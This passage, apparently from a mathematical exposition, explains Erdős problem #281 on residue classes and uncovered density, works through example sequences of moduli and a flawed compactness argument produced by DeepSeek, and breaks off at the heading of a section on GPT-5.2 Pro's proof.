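# Erdős problem #281 and the proof by GPT-5.2 Pro

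## What the problem asks and where it came from

Erdős problem #281 is a question in number theory about how much of the integers can remain after removing one residue class for each of infinitely many moduli. Paul Erdős and Ronald Graham posed it in 1980. Its number comes from the Erdős Problems website, a catalogue of questions from Erdős's papers and books. The website listed it as open until January 2026, when Neel Somani posted a proof produced by OpenAI's language model GPT-5.2 Pro. Soon afterwards, another contributor noticed that two much older theorems give a shorter proof.

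### Residue classes and density

For an integer n greater than 1, called the modulus, the residue class a mod n is the set of integers that leave the same remainder as a when divided by n. For example, 1 mod 4 is the set …, −7, −3, 1, 5, 9, …, which contains one in every four integers.

If two moduli are coprime, meaning that they share no factor above 1, then any residue class for the first overlaps any class for the second. By the Chinese remainder theorem, their overlap is a single residue class modulo the product. For example, the integers in both 2 mod 3 and 3 mod 5 are exactly those in 8 mod 15. One integer in three lies in the first class, one in five in the second and one in fifteen in both, so the proportions multiply like the probabilities of independent events. This fails when the moduli share a factor. The classes 1 mod 4 and 3 mod 6 overlap in 9 mod 12, which contains one integer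 in twelve rather than one in twenty-four, while 1 mod 4 and 0 mod 6 never overlap, since one contains only odd numbers and the other only even ones. Most of the difficulty in this subject comes from moduli that share factors.

The density of a set of positive integers is the limit, as N grows, of the share of 1, …, N that lies in the set. The multiples of 3 have density 1/3. The squares have density 0, although there are infinitely many of them. They make up 10 of the first 100 numbers and only 100 of the first 10,000. Some sets have no density because the share has no limit. For example, numbers whose first decimal digit is 1 account for 1,111 of the first 1,999 numbers, about 5/9, but there are no more of them before 10,000, so by 9,999 their share has dropped to 1/9. The share rises and falls in the same way between each later power of ten and the next. Such sets still have an upper density,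 the limsup of the share (here 5/9), and a lower density, the liminf (here 1/9).

Let n₁ < n₂ < n₃ < … be an infinite sequence of integers greater than 1. A choice of residues a picks one residue class aᵢ mod nᵢ for every modulus nᵢ. The uncovered set U(a) consists of the positive integers in none of the chosen classes, and the finite-stage uncovered set Uₖ(a) consists of those in none of the first k classes.

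Every finite-stage set has a density. Let L be the least common multiple of n₁, …, nₖ. Adding L to an integer changes none of its remainders modulo n₁, …, nₖ, so Uₖ(a) repeats with period L, and its density is the number of survivors in one period divided by L. This density can depend on which classes are removed. With the moduli 4 and 6, the period is 12. Removing 0 mod 4 and 0 mod 6 takes out 4, 6, 8 and 12 and leaves density 2/3, while removing 1 mod 4 and 0 mod 6 takes out 1, 5, 6, 9 and 12 and leaves 7/12. If the moduli are pairwise coprime, the Chinese remainder theorem gives the density (1 − 1/n₁)(1 − 1/n₂)…(1 − 1/nₖ) for every choice of classes. For example, the moduli 3, 5 and 7 always leave density 16/35.

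An infinite sequence of moduli has no common multiple, so U(a) has no period to count over and can fail to have a density. For example, suppose we remove the class m mod 1000·2ᵐ for every positive integer m whose first digit is 1. This removes every number with first digit 1. Each class also removes some larger numbers, m + 1000·2ᵐ and so on, but there are at most N/(1000·2ᵐ) of these up to N, and the sum over all m is below N/1000. The remaining numbers are those with other first digits, except for at most N/1000 of them up to N, and their share of the integers up to N keeps oscillating between roughly 4/9 and 8/9 as N grows.

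### The statement

Suppose that, whatever residue class one picks for each modulus, the integers outside all the classes have density 0. Erdős and Graham asked whether, for every ε > 0, there is then a number k, the same for every choice of classes, such that the integers outside the first k classes have density less than ε.

Write d for density. The hypothesis of #281 is:

- for every choice a, d(U(a)) = 0.

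The uniform conclusion is:

- for every ε > 0 there is a k such that, for every choice a, d(Uₖ(a)) < ε.

The order of "there is a k" and "for every choice a" matters. Under the hypothesis, the share of uncovered numbers tends to 0 as N grows for each fixed choice of classes, but the speed may be quite different for different choices. In the uniform conclusion, k comes first and depends only on ε and the moduli, so the same k must keep the uncovered density below ε for every choice of classes. If the two phrases were swapped, k could also depend on a, and since there are infinitely many choices, there would be no obvious bound on the required k as a varies.

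The set Uₖ(a) depends only on the first k classes, which can be chosen in n₁n₂…nₖ ways. Since this number is finite, there is a largest density they can leave uncovered, denoted Mₖ. For the moduli 4 and 6, M₁ is 3/4 and M₂ is 2/3. Another class can only remove more integers, so Mₖ never increases with k. The uniform conclusion is that Mₖ tends to 0.

The easy direction is that the uniform conclusion implies the hypothesis. Take any choice a and any ε > 0, and let k be the number that the uniform conclusion provides for ε. An integer that avoids all the classes avoids the first k of them, so U(a) lies inside Uₖ(a). For every N, the share of 1, …, N that lies in U(a) is therefore at most the share that lies in Uₖ(a), which tends to d(Uₖ(a)) < ε as N grows. So the upper density of U(a) is less than ε for every ε > 0, and must be 0. The lower density cannot be negative, so the density of U(a)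 exists and equals 0.

The uniform conclusion gives slightly more than the hypothesis. The set Uₖ(a) has period L, and the integers 1, …, N fit inside at most N/L + 1 full periods, so the share of them in Uₖ(a) is at most d(Uₖ(a))·(1 + L/N) ≤ Mₖ(1 + L/N). Since neither L nor Mₖ depends on the choice of a, the uniform conclusion gives a single N₀ such that, for every choice and every N > N₀, the share of 1, …, N left uncovered is below ε.

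The other direction is the actual problem. The inclusion of U(a) in Uₖ(a) does not prove it, because U(a) can be far thinner than every finite-stage set. In the first-digit example, each Uₖ(a) has density above 0.999, but the share of U(a) repeatedly falls to about 4/9.

### Covering congruences

The problem comes from *Old and new problems and results in combinatorial number theory* (Erdős and Graham, 1980), a 128-page survey of open questions arranged by topic. Its chapter on covering congruences falls between those on van der Waerden's theorem and on unit fractions. In the introduction to a chapter they published ahead of the book, under the same main title, Erdős and Graham explained that they had kept mostly to problems they had worked on themselves, and warned that some might prove disappointingly simple.

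Problem #281 belongs with the questions on covering congruences. A covering system is a finite collection of residue classes that together contain every integer; the interesting case is the one in which the moduli are all different and greater than 1. Filaseta, Ford and colleagues (2007), in *Sieving by large integers and covering systems of congruences*, open with this example:

0 mod 2, 0 mod 3, 1 mod 4, 1 mod 6, 11 mod 12.

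Checking one period of length 12 is enough. The first class covers the even numbers, the second covers 3 and 9, the third covers 1, 5 and 9, the fourth covers 1 and 7, and the last covers 11.

Erdős came to such systems through a question about primes. In 1934 Romanoff proved that the numbers of the form 2ᵏ + p, with p prime, have positive lower density, and he wrote to Erdős about odd numbers that are not of this form. Erdős found an entire arithmetic progression of them. The idea is to build an odd number x for which x − 2ᵏ is never prime, whatever k is. Suppose k is even. Then 2ᵏ leaves remainder 1 on division by 3, so if x also leaves remainder 1, then 3 divides x − 2ᵏ. If k is a multiple of 3, the same works with 7, because modulo 7 the powers of 2 repeat with period 3. The primes 5, 17, 13 and 241 go in the same way with the periods 4, 8, 12 and 24. Now the classes

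0 mod 2, 0 mod 3, 1 mod 4, 3 mod 8, 7 mod 12, 23 mod 24

form a covering system, so every exponent k lies in at least one of them. Give x the matching remainder modulo each of the six primes, which the Chinese remainder theorem allows, and one of those primes divides x − 2ᵏ for every k. Two further conditions finish the job: x is odd, and x lies in 3 mod 31, which prevents x − 2ᵏ from being one of the six primes itself. All the conditions together describe a single residue class, and none of its members is a power of 2 plus a prime.

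The modulus 6 cannot be used for this purpose, because the powers of 2 do not repeat with period exactly 6 modulo any prime. Erdős therefore had to find a covering system without it, "which is easy", as he wrote in *Problems and Results in Number Theory*.

Covering systems began as a tool, but Erdős soon cared about them for their own sake. In *On some problems in number theory*, he called covering congruences "perhaps the most interesting new problem" he had raised so far. He mainly had in mind the minimum modulus problem from 1950, which is whether the smallest modulus of a covering system with distinct moduli can be arbitrarily large. He expected that it could, and according to *The Case of the Second Smallest Modulus* (2026), he offered first $10 and later $1000 for a solution. When he and Graham wrote their book, the record was a system by Choi with smallest modulus 20.

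Hough (2013) proved Erdős wrong in *Solution of the minimum modulus problem for covering systems*, showing that the smallest modulus is never more than 10¹⁶. Hough removed the classes in stages, according to the size of the primes that divide their moduli, and used the Lovász local lemma, a probability tool for weakly dependent events, to show that some integers remain uncovered after each stage. Balister, Bollobás and colleagues (2018), in *On the Erdős Covering Problem*, lowered the bound to 616,000 with a simpler method. They take the primes one at a time and, after each, move probability weight from the integers just covered to those still uncovered, without raising the weight of any point too much. If the weights covered at each prime add up to less than 1, some integer is left uncovered. Dai, Li and colleagues (November 2026), in *On the moduli of distinct covering systems*, refined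 this method to lower the bound to 14,000, and to 13,278 with a computer. The best known construction, which Owens found in 2014, has smallest modulus 42, so the true maximum is between 42 and 13,278.

### The best choice and the worst

A covering system leaves no integer uncovered. Balister and colleagues credit Erdős and Graham's 1980 work with starting the study of the density left uncovered when the classes do not include every integer. One conjecture from that year concerns moduli that all lie between N and KN for a fixed K. The conjecture was that if N is large enough, the uncovered density stays above some positive constant, whichever classes are chosen. Filaseta and colleagues proved it and showed that the constant can be any number below 1/K. If K is 2, for instance, at least 49 per cent of the integers remain uncovered once N is large.

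That conjecture and the minimum modulus problem are both about the choice of classes that covers the most, while problem #281 is about the choice that covers the least. Its hypothesis must hold for every choice, and its conclusion is a bound on Mₖ, the largest density that any choice leaves uncovered at stage k.

The opening example shows how far apart the two can be. With the moduli 2, 3, 4, 6 and 12, the best choice leaves density 0. Now take the zero choice instead, in which every aᵢ is 0, so that one removes exactly the multiples of the moduli. Every multiple of 4, 6 or 12 is already a multiple of 2, so the last three classes accomplish nothing, and the numbers divisible by neither 2 nor 3 survive. Their density is 1/3. No choice can do worse, because any class modulo 2 and any class modulo 3 already bring the density down to 1/3 between them. A random choice falls in between. Each integer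 escapes a random class modulo n with probability 1 − 1/n, independently for the different moduli, so the average uncovered density over all choices is

(1/2)(2/3)(3/4)(5/6)(11/12) = 55/288,

or about 0.19.

The contrast between good and bad choices of classes becomes extreme with many large moduli. Suppose the moduli are all the integers above N and up to N^(1+η), where η is a small positive number. A greedy choice takes the moduli in turn and removes, for each n, the class containing the largest share of the integers that remain. That share is at least 1/n, so the density left at the end is at most the product of the factors 1 − 1/n, which telescopes to about N^(−η) and tends to 0 as N grows. Filaseta and colleagues cite early work of Erdős showing that, for any ε > 0, one can fix η so small that the worst choice leaves density at least 1 − ε for all large N. Information about good choices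 therefore has little bearing on #281.

*Problem #278*, a neighbouring entry in the catalogue, concerns finite lists of moduli. The first part is how much a suitable choice of the aᵢ can cover, and the second is whether taking all the aᵢ equal covers the least. Simpson settled the second part in 1986, showing that the answer is yes. Filaseta and colleagues credit Rogers with the equivalent fact about taking every aᵢ to be zero. This fact means that Mₖ is the density of the integers not divisible by any of the first k moduli.

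The answer to #281 is yes. The obvious short compactness argument fails at the step from the density of U(a) to the densities of the sets Uₖ(a). GPT-5.2 Pro's proof handles this step by moving to the profinite integers, a compact group on which densities become measures, and by shifting the chosen classes. A variant of the proof needs no ergodic theory. The older proof starts from the case where every chosen class is 0 and combines Rogers's theorem with a theorem of Davenport and Erdős on sets of multiples.

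## Four sequences of moduli that test the condition

The hypothesis of #281 must hold for every choice of classes, so it is a condition on the moduli alone, and only some sequences satisfy it. The obvious first thing to check is the sum of the reciprocals 1/n₁ + 1/n₂ + …, since a class modulo n contains one in every n integers. A sum of 1 would be enough to cover everything if the classes never overlapped, but in practice they overlap a lot, by an amount that depends on the factors the moduli share.

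### Primes

Let the moduli be the primes 2, 3, 5, 7, 11, … . They are pairwise coprime, so every choice of classes leaves the same density at stage k, namely the product

Pₖ = (1 − 1/n₁)(1 − 1/n₂)…(1 − 1/nₖ).

The first six values are 0.5, 0.3333, 0.2667, 0.2286, 0.2078 and 0.1918. For ε = 0.2, the uniform conclusion therefore holds with k = 6 for all 30,030 ways of choosing a class modulo each of 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13.

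Smaller values of ε require many more primes. Getting below 0.1 takes the first 55 primes, up to 257. By a theorem of Mertens, the product over the primes up to x is close to 0.5615/log x, where log is the natural logarithm, so getting below 0.01 takes all the primes up to about 2.4 × 10²⁴. This growth is consistent with the uniform conclusion, which requires only that some k exists.

Since 1 − x ≤ e^(−x), Pₖ is at most e^(−(1/n₁ + … + 1/nₖ)), which tends to 0 because the sum of the reciprocals of the primes diverges, as Euler proved. The argument needs only that the moduli are pairwise coprime and that their reciprocal sum diverges, so every such sequence satisfies the uniform conclusion and therefore the hypothesis. Tenenbaum calls the coprime case particularly straightforward in *On block Behrend sequences*.

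The primes are also the fastest possible sequence. Scourfield, reviewing a 1994 paper by Erdős, Hall and Tenenbaum, records their theorem that removing only the multiples of k moduli always leaves at least the product of 1 − 1/p over the first k primes. To prove this bound, we pick one prime factor of each modulus. Every multiple of the modulus is a multiple of that prime, so removing the multiples of the primes removes at least as much. We have picked at most k different primes, and they leave the least when they are the first k primes. Since the first five primes leave 0.2078, no sequence of moduli reaches ε = 0.2 with fewer than six.

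### Squares of primes

The moduli 4, 9, 25, 49, … are also pairwise coprime, but the sum of their reciprocals converges to about 0.452. The densities at the first four stages are 0.75, 0.667, 0.64 and 0.627, and they decrease towards 6/π² ≈ 0.608, so the uniform conclusion fails for ε = 0.6, for instance.

The hypothesis also fails when the moduli are the squares of the primes. The zero choice leaves uncovered the integers that no square of a prime divides. These are the squarefree numbers, and their density is 6/π². There are 61 of them up to 100 and 608 up to 1,000.

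A convergent reciprocal sum rules out the hypothesis for any moduli, coprime or not. When the moduli share factors, the density at stage k varies with the choice, but the average density over all n₁n₂…nₖ choices is still Pₖ. Filaseta and colleagues prove this for any finite set of moduli, by the argument used above for 2, 3, 4, 6 and 12. With the moduli 4 and 6, for example, 12 of the 24 choices leave a density of 2/3, and the other 12, whose two classes do not meet, leave 7/12. The average is 5/8, which equals (3/4)(5/6).

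Now suppose the reciprocals sum to a finite number S. For x between 0 and 1/2, 1 − x is at least 4^(−x), so Pₖ ≥ 4^(−S) for every k. Some choice of congruence classes leaves at least the average density uncovered, so Mₖ ≥ 4^(−S) as well, and the uniform conclusion fails.

This does not yet show that the hypothesis fails. For that one needs a single choice a for which U(a) does not have density 0, and the averaging argument might pick out a different choice at each k. The zero choice gets around this problem. Leonetti and Sanna (2017), in *A note on primes in certain residue classes*, state the inequality that Heilbronn and Rohrbach proved independently in 1937: the integers divisible by none of n₁, …, nₖ have density at least Pₖ. So the zero choice is never below average. (It is in fact always the worst choice, by the theorem of Rogers, but the weaker inequality is enough here.)

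The inequality follows by induction on k. Let Uₖ(0) be the set that the zero choice leaves at stage k. Stage k removes the multiples nₖm of nₖ that are still in Uₖ₋₁(0). For each of these, m is also in Uₖ₋₁(0), because any modulus that divides m also divides nₖm. The removed numbers are therefore nₖ times members of Uₖ₋₁(0), so their density is at most d(Uₖ₋₁(0))/nₖ. Hence Uₖ(0) has density at least (1 − 1/nₖ)·d(Uₖ₋₁(0)), and applying this repeatedly, back to the first modulus, gives the lower bound Pₖ.

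The last step is to pass from the finite stages to the full uncovered set U(0). An integer up to N that lies in Uₖ(0) but not in U(0) is a multiple of some later modulus nᵢ, and nᵢ has at most N/nᵢ multiples up to N. So for every N, the later moduli lower the share of uncovered integers by at most the tail 1/nₖ₊₁ + 1/nₖ₊₂ + …, and the lower density of U(0) is at least 4^(−S) minus this tail. The tail tends to 0 as k grows, so the lower density is at least 4^(−S), and the hypothesis fails.

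The last step depends on the classes being 0 mod nᵢ. Another class modulo nᵢ can have ⌊N/nᵢ⌋ + 1 members up to N, one more than the class 0 has, and with infinitely many classes these extra members can add up. In the first-digit example above, the reciprocal sum was below 1/1000, and nearly all the integers that the classes removed were extra members.

Tenenbaum (2013), in *Some of Erdős' unconventional problems in number theory, thirty-four years later*, discusses the same condition under the name "Behrend sequence". This is a sequence of moduli whose multiples have density 1, which means that the zero choice leaves density 0. The sum of the reciprocals of such a sequence must diverge. Any sequence that satisfies the hypothesis of #281 is a Behrend sequence, since the zero choice is one of the choices.

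### Even numbers

The reciprocals of 2, 4, 6, 8, … add up to half the harmonic series, which diverges, but the sequence still fails the hypothesis. Under the zero choice, the first modulus removes all the even numbers, the other moduli remove nothing more, and the odd numbers remain, with density 1/2.

Most choices leave a far lower density. The average density at stage k is (1 − 1/2)(1 − 1/4)…(1 − 1/(2k)), which is roughly 1/√(πk), or about 0.056 after 100 moduli. One good choice contains the classes 0 mod 2, 1 mod 4, 3 mod 8, 7 mod 16 and so on, each of which removes half of what the previous ones left. Since the average tends to 0 and the density for any given choice never increases with k, a random choice leaves density 0 with probability 1. The answer to #281 would therefore be no if the hypothesis required density 0 only for almost every choice, because the even numbers would satisfy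 that weaker hypothesis even though Mₖ never drops below 1/2.

The even numbers fail the condition because they share the factor 2. More generally, as a remark in the forum of the Erdős Problems website points out, any sequence of moduli that satisfies the hypothesis contains an infinite subsequence whose members are pairwise coprime. To prove this, we start with n₁ and keep adding the next modulus that is coprime to all those already picked. Suppose this stops after finitely many steps, and let Q be the product of the moduli picked (for the even numbers, Q is 2). Then every modulus shares a prime factor with Q, so an integer coprime to Q cannot be a multiple of any modulus. The zero choice therefore leaves every integer coprime to Q. These integers have positive density, equal to the product of 1 − 1/p over the primes p that divide Q, so the hypothesis fails.

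A sequence can have both a divergent reciprocal sum and an infinite coprime subsequence and still fail the condition. Take the even numbers together with the squares of the odd primes, which gives the moduli 2, 4, 6, 8, 9, 10, … . The squares 4, 9, 25, 49, … form an infinite coprime subsequence, but choosing the class 0 for every modulus leaves the odd squarefree numbers uncovered, and these have density 4/π², or about 0.405.

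This example is somewhat artificial because the useless moduli are easy to spot. Tenenbaum quotes a subtler example from Erdős. Its moduli are all the integers between 2ᵏ and 2ᵏ(1 + 1/k), for every k. Each block contributes about 1/k to the reciprocal sum, so the sum diverges, but the zero choice leaves positive density. Erdős expected that lengthening the blocks by replacing 1/k with 1/k^β would reduce this density to 0 once β fell below some threshold between 0 and 1. Later theorems by Hall and Tenenbaum put the threshold at log 2, about 0.693. The reciprocal sum diverges for every β up to 1, so its divergence does not determine which side of the threshold a sequence is on.

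### Products of two primes

Pairwise coprime moduli with a divergent reciprocal sum satisfy the uniform conclusion, and adding moduli can only shrink the set of uncovered integers. So #281 would follow if every sequence satisfying the hypothesis contained a pairwise coprime subsequence with a divergent reciprocal sum. The forum remark supplies a coprime subsequence but does not establish whether its reciprocal sum diverges.

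The hope fails for the products of two primes, including squares of primes (4, 6, 9, 10, 14, 15, 21, 22, 25, 26, …). Every integer with at least two prime factors, counted with multiplicity, is a multiple of one of these, so the zero choice leaves only 1 and the primes. These have density 0. They make up 26 of the first 100 integers, 169 of the first 1,000 and 78,499 of the first million.

The finite stages take a little more work. Consider only the products of two primes up to some bound x. Any positive integer factors uniquely as r·s, where r contains all its prime factors up to x and s contains the rest. It avoids every one of these products exactly when r is 1 or a single prime. Let P be the product of 1 − 1/p over the primes up to x. This is the density of the integers with r = 1. For each prime p up to x, the integers with r = p are p times those with r = 1, so their density is P/p.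 Altogether the zero choice leaves

P·(1 + the sum of 1/p over the primes p up to x).

The primes 2, 3, 5 and 7 have ten such products: 4, 6, 9, 10, 14, 15, 21, 25, 35 and 49. P is 8/35 and the sum of the primes' reciprocals is 247/210, so the density is (8/35)(457/210), or about 0.497. The average over all choices of residue classes for the same ten moduli is lower, about 0.377.

As x grows, P shrinks like 1/log x while the second factor grows only like log log x, so the density tends to 0, but very slowly. The 325 products of two primes below 100 leave a density of 0.337, and the density doesn't fall below 0.2 until the primes reach about 22,000. In *An Analogue of Rogers' Theorem on Sieving in Commutative Rings*, Kucheriaviy (2026) states Rogers's theorem for any finite collection of residue classes. The theorem extends these bounds from the zero choice to every other choice. So Mₖ tends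 to 0, and the products of two primes satisfy both the hypothesis and the uniform conclusion.

In any pairwise coprime subsequence, each prime divides at most one member. A member p² contributes 1/p² to the reciprocal sum, and a member pq with p and q different contributes 1/(pq), which is at most the average of 1/p² and 1/q². The whole sum is therefore at most the sum of 1/p² over all primes, about 0.452. Because it is finite, the coprime case does not apply to any subsequence.

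Applied to this sequence, the procedure from the proof of the forum remark picks out the squares of the primes (4, 9, 25, 49 and so on). Removing one class for each of these moduli leaves a set of density 6/π² ≈ 0.608. No other coprime subsequence leaves less, because replacing pq by p² and q² never increases the product of the factors 1 − 1/n. A density below 0.608 therefore requires moduli that share factors, such as 6, 10 and 15. The coprime case does not settle the problem, because the combined effect of such moduli depends on which classes one removes.

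Classifying the sequences by whether they satisfy the hypothesis is also an unpromising way to start. Erdős wrote that it "seems very difficult" to find a necessary and sufficient condition for almost all integers to be multiples of some modulus. Ruzsa and Tenenbaum found a criterion for the case where every modulus has at most two prime factors, but according to Tenenbaum even that case has no simple answer. He considers an effective criterion hopeless in general. A proof of #281 therefore needs to derive the uniform conclusion from the hypothesis without knowing which sequences satisfy either.

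## A short argument that fails, and the gap it leaves

After Somani posted GPT-5.2 Pro's proof, a Hacker News commenter gave the same prompt to DeepSeek, a language model from the Chinese company of the same name. DeepSeek took much less time than GPT-5.2 Pro's 41 minutes and produced a proof only a few lines long. The commenter then showed both proofs to Anthropic's model Opus, which wrongly judged them equivalent, since DeepSeek's proof contains a false step.

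The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the hypothesis of #281 holds but the uniform conclusion fails for some ε. Then for every k, some choice of the first k classes leaves density at least ε. DeepSeek argued as follows:

- Compactness step: there is a single infinite choice a for which Uₖ(a) has density at least ε at every stage k.
- Limit step: the sets Uₖ(a) are periodic and decreasing, so their intersection U(a) also has density at least ε.

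This would contradict the hypothesis, which gives U(a) density 0. The compactness step is correct and the limit step is not.

### One choice for all stages

If the uniform conclusion fails, we get a bad choice for each k, but the bad choices for different k might be unrelated. For example, the bad choice of 100 classes need not begin with the bad choice of 99. The compactness step produces one infinite choice that is bad at every stage.

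The finite choices of classes form a tree. The root is the empty choice. Its n₁ children are the classes modulo n₁, each of these has n₂ children, and so on, so level k contains all n₁n₂…nₖ ways of choosing the first k classes. An infinite path from the root is a choice of one class for every modulus.

We now keep only the nodes whose classes leave density at least ε uncovered. For example, if the first two moduli are 4 and 6 and ε is 0.6, all four nodes at level 1 stay, since each leaves 3/4. At level 2, we keep the 12 nodes whose two classes overlap, which leave 2/3, and discard the other 12, which leave 7/12.

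Dropping the last class from a choice can only uncover more integers, so whenever we keep a node we also keep its parent. The nodes we keep therefore still form a tree. Since Mₖ ≥ ε for every k, the tree has at least one node at every level, so it is infinite.

The root has infinitely many remaining nodes below it but only finitely many children, so at least one child also has infinitely many remaining nodes below it. The same argument applies to that child, and repeating it gives an infinite path. The classes along this path make up a choice a for which every Uₖ(a) has density at least ε.

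This is König's lemma. DeepSeek wrote it in topological terms, with nested closed sets in a compact space, but the content is the same. The lemma requires finite branching. If a root has one branch of length 1, one of length 2, one of length 3 and so on, the tree has nodes at every level but no infinite path.

The lemma gives little control over which path the walk finds. By Rogers's theorem, choosing aᵢ = 0 for every i leaves the largest density at every stage, so that path always stays in the tree. The tree may contain many other paths, and the limit step would have to work for whichever path the walk follows.

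### Positive density at every stage and nothing at the end

Take nᵢ = 4ⁱ and aᵢ = i, so that the classes are 1 mod 4, 2 mod 16, 3 mod 64, 4 mod 256 and so on. These first four classes do not overlap, so the densities at the first four stages are

3/4, 11/16, 43/64, 171/256.

The next class, 5 mod 1024, lies inside 1 mod 4, so it removes nothing new. However many classes we remove, they take out at most 1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + … = 1/3 of the integers, so the density of what remains never falls below 2/3. But the class m mod 4ᵐ contains m itself, so every positive integer m has been removed by stage m, and the uncovered set U(a) is empty.

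Of the integers from 1 to 256, 171 survive the first four stages, and none survive the first 256. The survivors at stage 256 still make up at least two thirds of all positive integers, but they all lie above 256. For fixed k, the share of 1, …, N that lies in Uₖ(a) tends to at least 2/3 as N grows, but for fixed N it reaches 0 as k grows. The limit step swaps these two limits without justification.

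Another commenter in the Hacker News discussion gave a similar counterexample. For each n, it removes the integers whose remainder modulo 6ⁿ is less than 2ⁿ. This is one integer in 3ⁿ, so any finite number of stages removes less than 1/3 + 1/9 + 1/27 + … = 1/2 of the integers. Yet every positive integer m is eventually removed, because once 2ⁿ exceeds m, the remainder of m modulo 6ⁿ is m itself. The example removes 2ⁿ classes for the modulus 6ⁿ, so it isn't a choice of residues in the sense of #281, but it does refute the general claim about decreasing periodic sets that DeepSeek relied on.

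Neither example is a counterexample to #281. The moduli 4, 16, 64, … do not satisfy the hypothesis, since the zero choice removes only the multiples of 4 and leaves density 3/4. No moduli that satisfy the hypothesis could provide an example like this one. Their finite-stage densities tend to 0 for every choice because the answer to #281 is yes, but a proof of #281 cannot assume that.

The argument also fails for coprime moduli. Araújo (2026), in *Sarnak's Program for Erdős Sieves. Part I*, removes the two classes i and −i modulo the square of the i-th prime, pᵢ. The density stays above 0.32 at every finite stage, but 0 is the only integer left once all the classes are removed. If only the class i mod pᵢ² is removed for each i, the density stays above 6/π² ≈ 0.608, but no positive integer is left. Removing 0 mod pᵢ² instead gives the same finite-stage densities but leaves the squarefree numbers,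 which have density 6/π². So the finite-stage densities of a choice do not determine the density of the set it leaves uncovered.

The argument does not account for how much the later classes remove. For any L, the integers in U_L(a) but not in U(a) avoid the first L classes but fall into a later one. The density of U(a) exists and equals the limit of the finite-stage densities exactly when the upper density of these late removals tends to 0 as L grows. Araújo calls this property "weak light tails" and proves the equivalence for pairwise coprime moduli whose removed shares have a finite sum. In the example with powers of 4, the late removals include every positive integer in U_L(a), so their density is at least 2/3 for every L.

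### Sets with no density at all

In these examples U(a) has density 0, but in the first-digit example above it had no density, and this can happen even for the zero choice. In the early 1930s it was conjectured that the multiples of any sequence of integers have a density (Erdős, Hall and Tenenbaum, 1994, *On the densities of sets of multiples*). Besicovitch disproved this in 1934. For every ε > 0, he found a set of multiples whose lower density is below ε and whose upper density is above 1/2 (Dymek, Kasjan and Kułaga-Przymus, 2025, *A note on ℬ-free sets and the existence of natural density*).

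The moduli in Besicovitch's example are all the integers in a series of blocks, each running from just above some T to 2T, with huge gaps between the blocks. The multiples of the integers in one block have a density, which tends to 0 as T grows. (This follows from Erdős's early work on the worst choice of moduli between N and N^(1+η).) So we can pick blocks whose multiples have densities adding up to less than ε. If we also start each new block far enough out, the multiples of the earlier blocks make up less than ε of the integers up to T, and the new block and later ones have no multiples in that range. But every integer from just above T to 2T is a modulus, and so a multiple of itself, which means that multiples make up more than half of the integers up to 2T.

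The share of uncovered integers therefore drops from above 1 − ε at T to below 1/2 at 2T, then climbs back before the next block. Erdős and colleagues show with a short calculation that if the multiples of such blocks have a density, it must be 1. If the density is α, there are about 2αT multiples up to 2T. About αT of these are up to T, and another T are between T and 2T, so 2α = α + 1 and α = 1.

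A proof by contradiction can still work if U(a) has no density, because a positive upper density would also contradict the hypothesis. In Besicovitch's example the upper density is positive, since the uncovered share returns to roughly its finite-stage value just before each new block. Davenport and Erdős proved that for the zero choice the upper density of the uncovered set always equals the limit of the finite-stage densities.

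They also proved that a set of multiples always has a logarithmic density, which weights each integer m by 1/m. It is the limit, as N grows, of the sum of 1/m over the members of the set up to N, divided by log N. Many sets with no ordinary density have a logarithmic one. For example, the numbers with first digit 1 have logarithmic density log 2/log 10, about 0.301, although their share of the integers up to N keeps swinging between 1/9 and 5/9 as N grows.

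When the classes are arbitrary, the uncovered set need not have a logarithmic density. Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 486* states a very general form of the question in the proof-checking language Lean: if any number of classes modulo n are removed for each n, must the remaining integers have a logarithmic density? Araújo gives a counterexample. Araújo's general definition of a sieve allows several classes for each modulus, but the counterexample removes only one, so it is a choice of residues in the sense of #281.

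The moduli are the fourth powers of the primes (16, 81, 625, 2401, …). Squaring repeatedly from 2 gives 2, 4, 16, 256, 65,536, and so on. Let S contain the integers in every other gap of this sequence, including the upper endpoint, so that S consists of 3 and 4, then 17 to 256, and so on. For the i-th prime pᵢ, remove i mod pᵢ⁴ if i lies in S, and 0 mod pᵢ⁴ otherwise. The first four classes are 0 mod 16, 0 mod 81, 3 mod 625 and 4 mod 2401.

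Every i in S now lies in its own class, so U(a) contains no member of S. Squaring a number doubles its logarithm, so each gap accounts for half of the total weight up to its end, the gap before it for a quarter, and so on. At the end of a gap that belongs to S, the weighted share of S is therefore close to 1/2 + 1/8 + 1/32 + … = 2/3. At the end of the next gap it is close to 1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + … = 1/3. The classes also remove some integers outside S, but these have a weighted share below 1/10. The weighted share of U(a) is thus at most about 1/3 at the end of each gap in S and at least about 0.57 at the end of each of the others, so it has no limit. The finite-stage densities, however, are all above 90/π⁴, or about 0.924.

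According to Araújo, this contradicts a proposition that Ekedahl published in 1991, so human mathematicians have made mistakes here too. A user of the Erdős Problems website independently found another counterexample with a language model.

### What a proof has to supply

Neither of the two natural ways to repair the limit step is enough for #281. The first is to restrict what the classes remove. In the examples with powers of 4 and powers of primes, the step fails because the smallest member of each class can be far below the modulus. Araújo proves that if each class removes only members at least as large as its modulus, and the reciprocals of the moduli have a finite sum, then the final density is the limit of the finite-stage densities. The proof is the tail estimate used above for the zero choice. But any moduli that satisfy the hypothesis of #281 have a divergent reciprocal sum, so the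 tail is infinite and the estimate gives no useful bound.

The other is to restrict the choice. *Besicovitch covering numbers for ℬ-free and other shifts* (2025) proves that if every class contains one of finitely many fixed integers, then the logarithmic density of the uncovered set exists and equals the limit of the finite-stage densities. The upper density is never smaller than the logarithmic density, so the contradiction would follow for these choices. The zero choice is one of them, since every class contains 0. The choice i mod 4ⁱ is not, because any fixed integer g lies in only finitely many of its classes. Once i is large enough that 4ⁱ > |g − i|, the class i mod 4ⁱ contains g only if g = i. The walk through the tree might produce a choice like this one.

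With the moduli 4ⁱ and ε = 2/3, the tree contains the path 1, 2, 3, 4, …, which leaves no integers uncovered, and the path 0, 0, 0, 0, …, which leaves three quarters of them uncovered. Of these two, only the zero path contradicts the hypothesis. Since the hypothesis covers every choice, we can discard the first path we find and look for one that contradicts it.

So the compactness step can stay, but a correct proof must replace the limit step. Given a choice a whose finite-stage densities never fall below ε, the new step must produce a choice b, possibly different from a, for which U(b) itself has positive upper density. GPT-5.2 Pro's proof obtains b by shifting the classes of a, while the older proof takes b to be the zero choice and applies the theorem of Davenport and Erdős.

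## GPT-5.2 Pro's proof, part one: densities become measures

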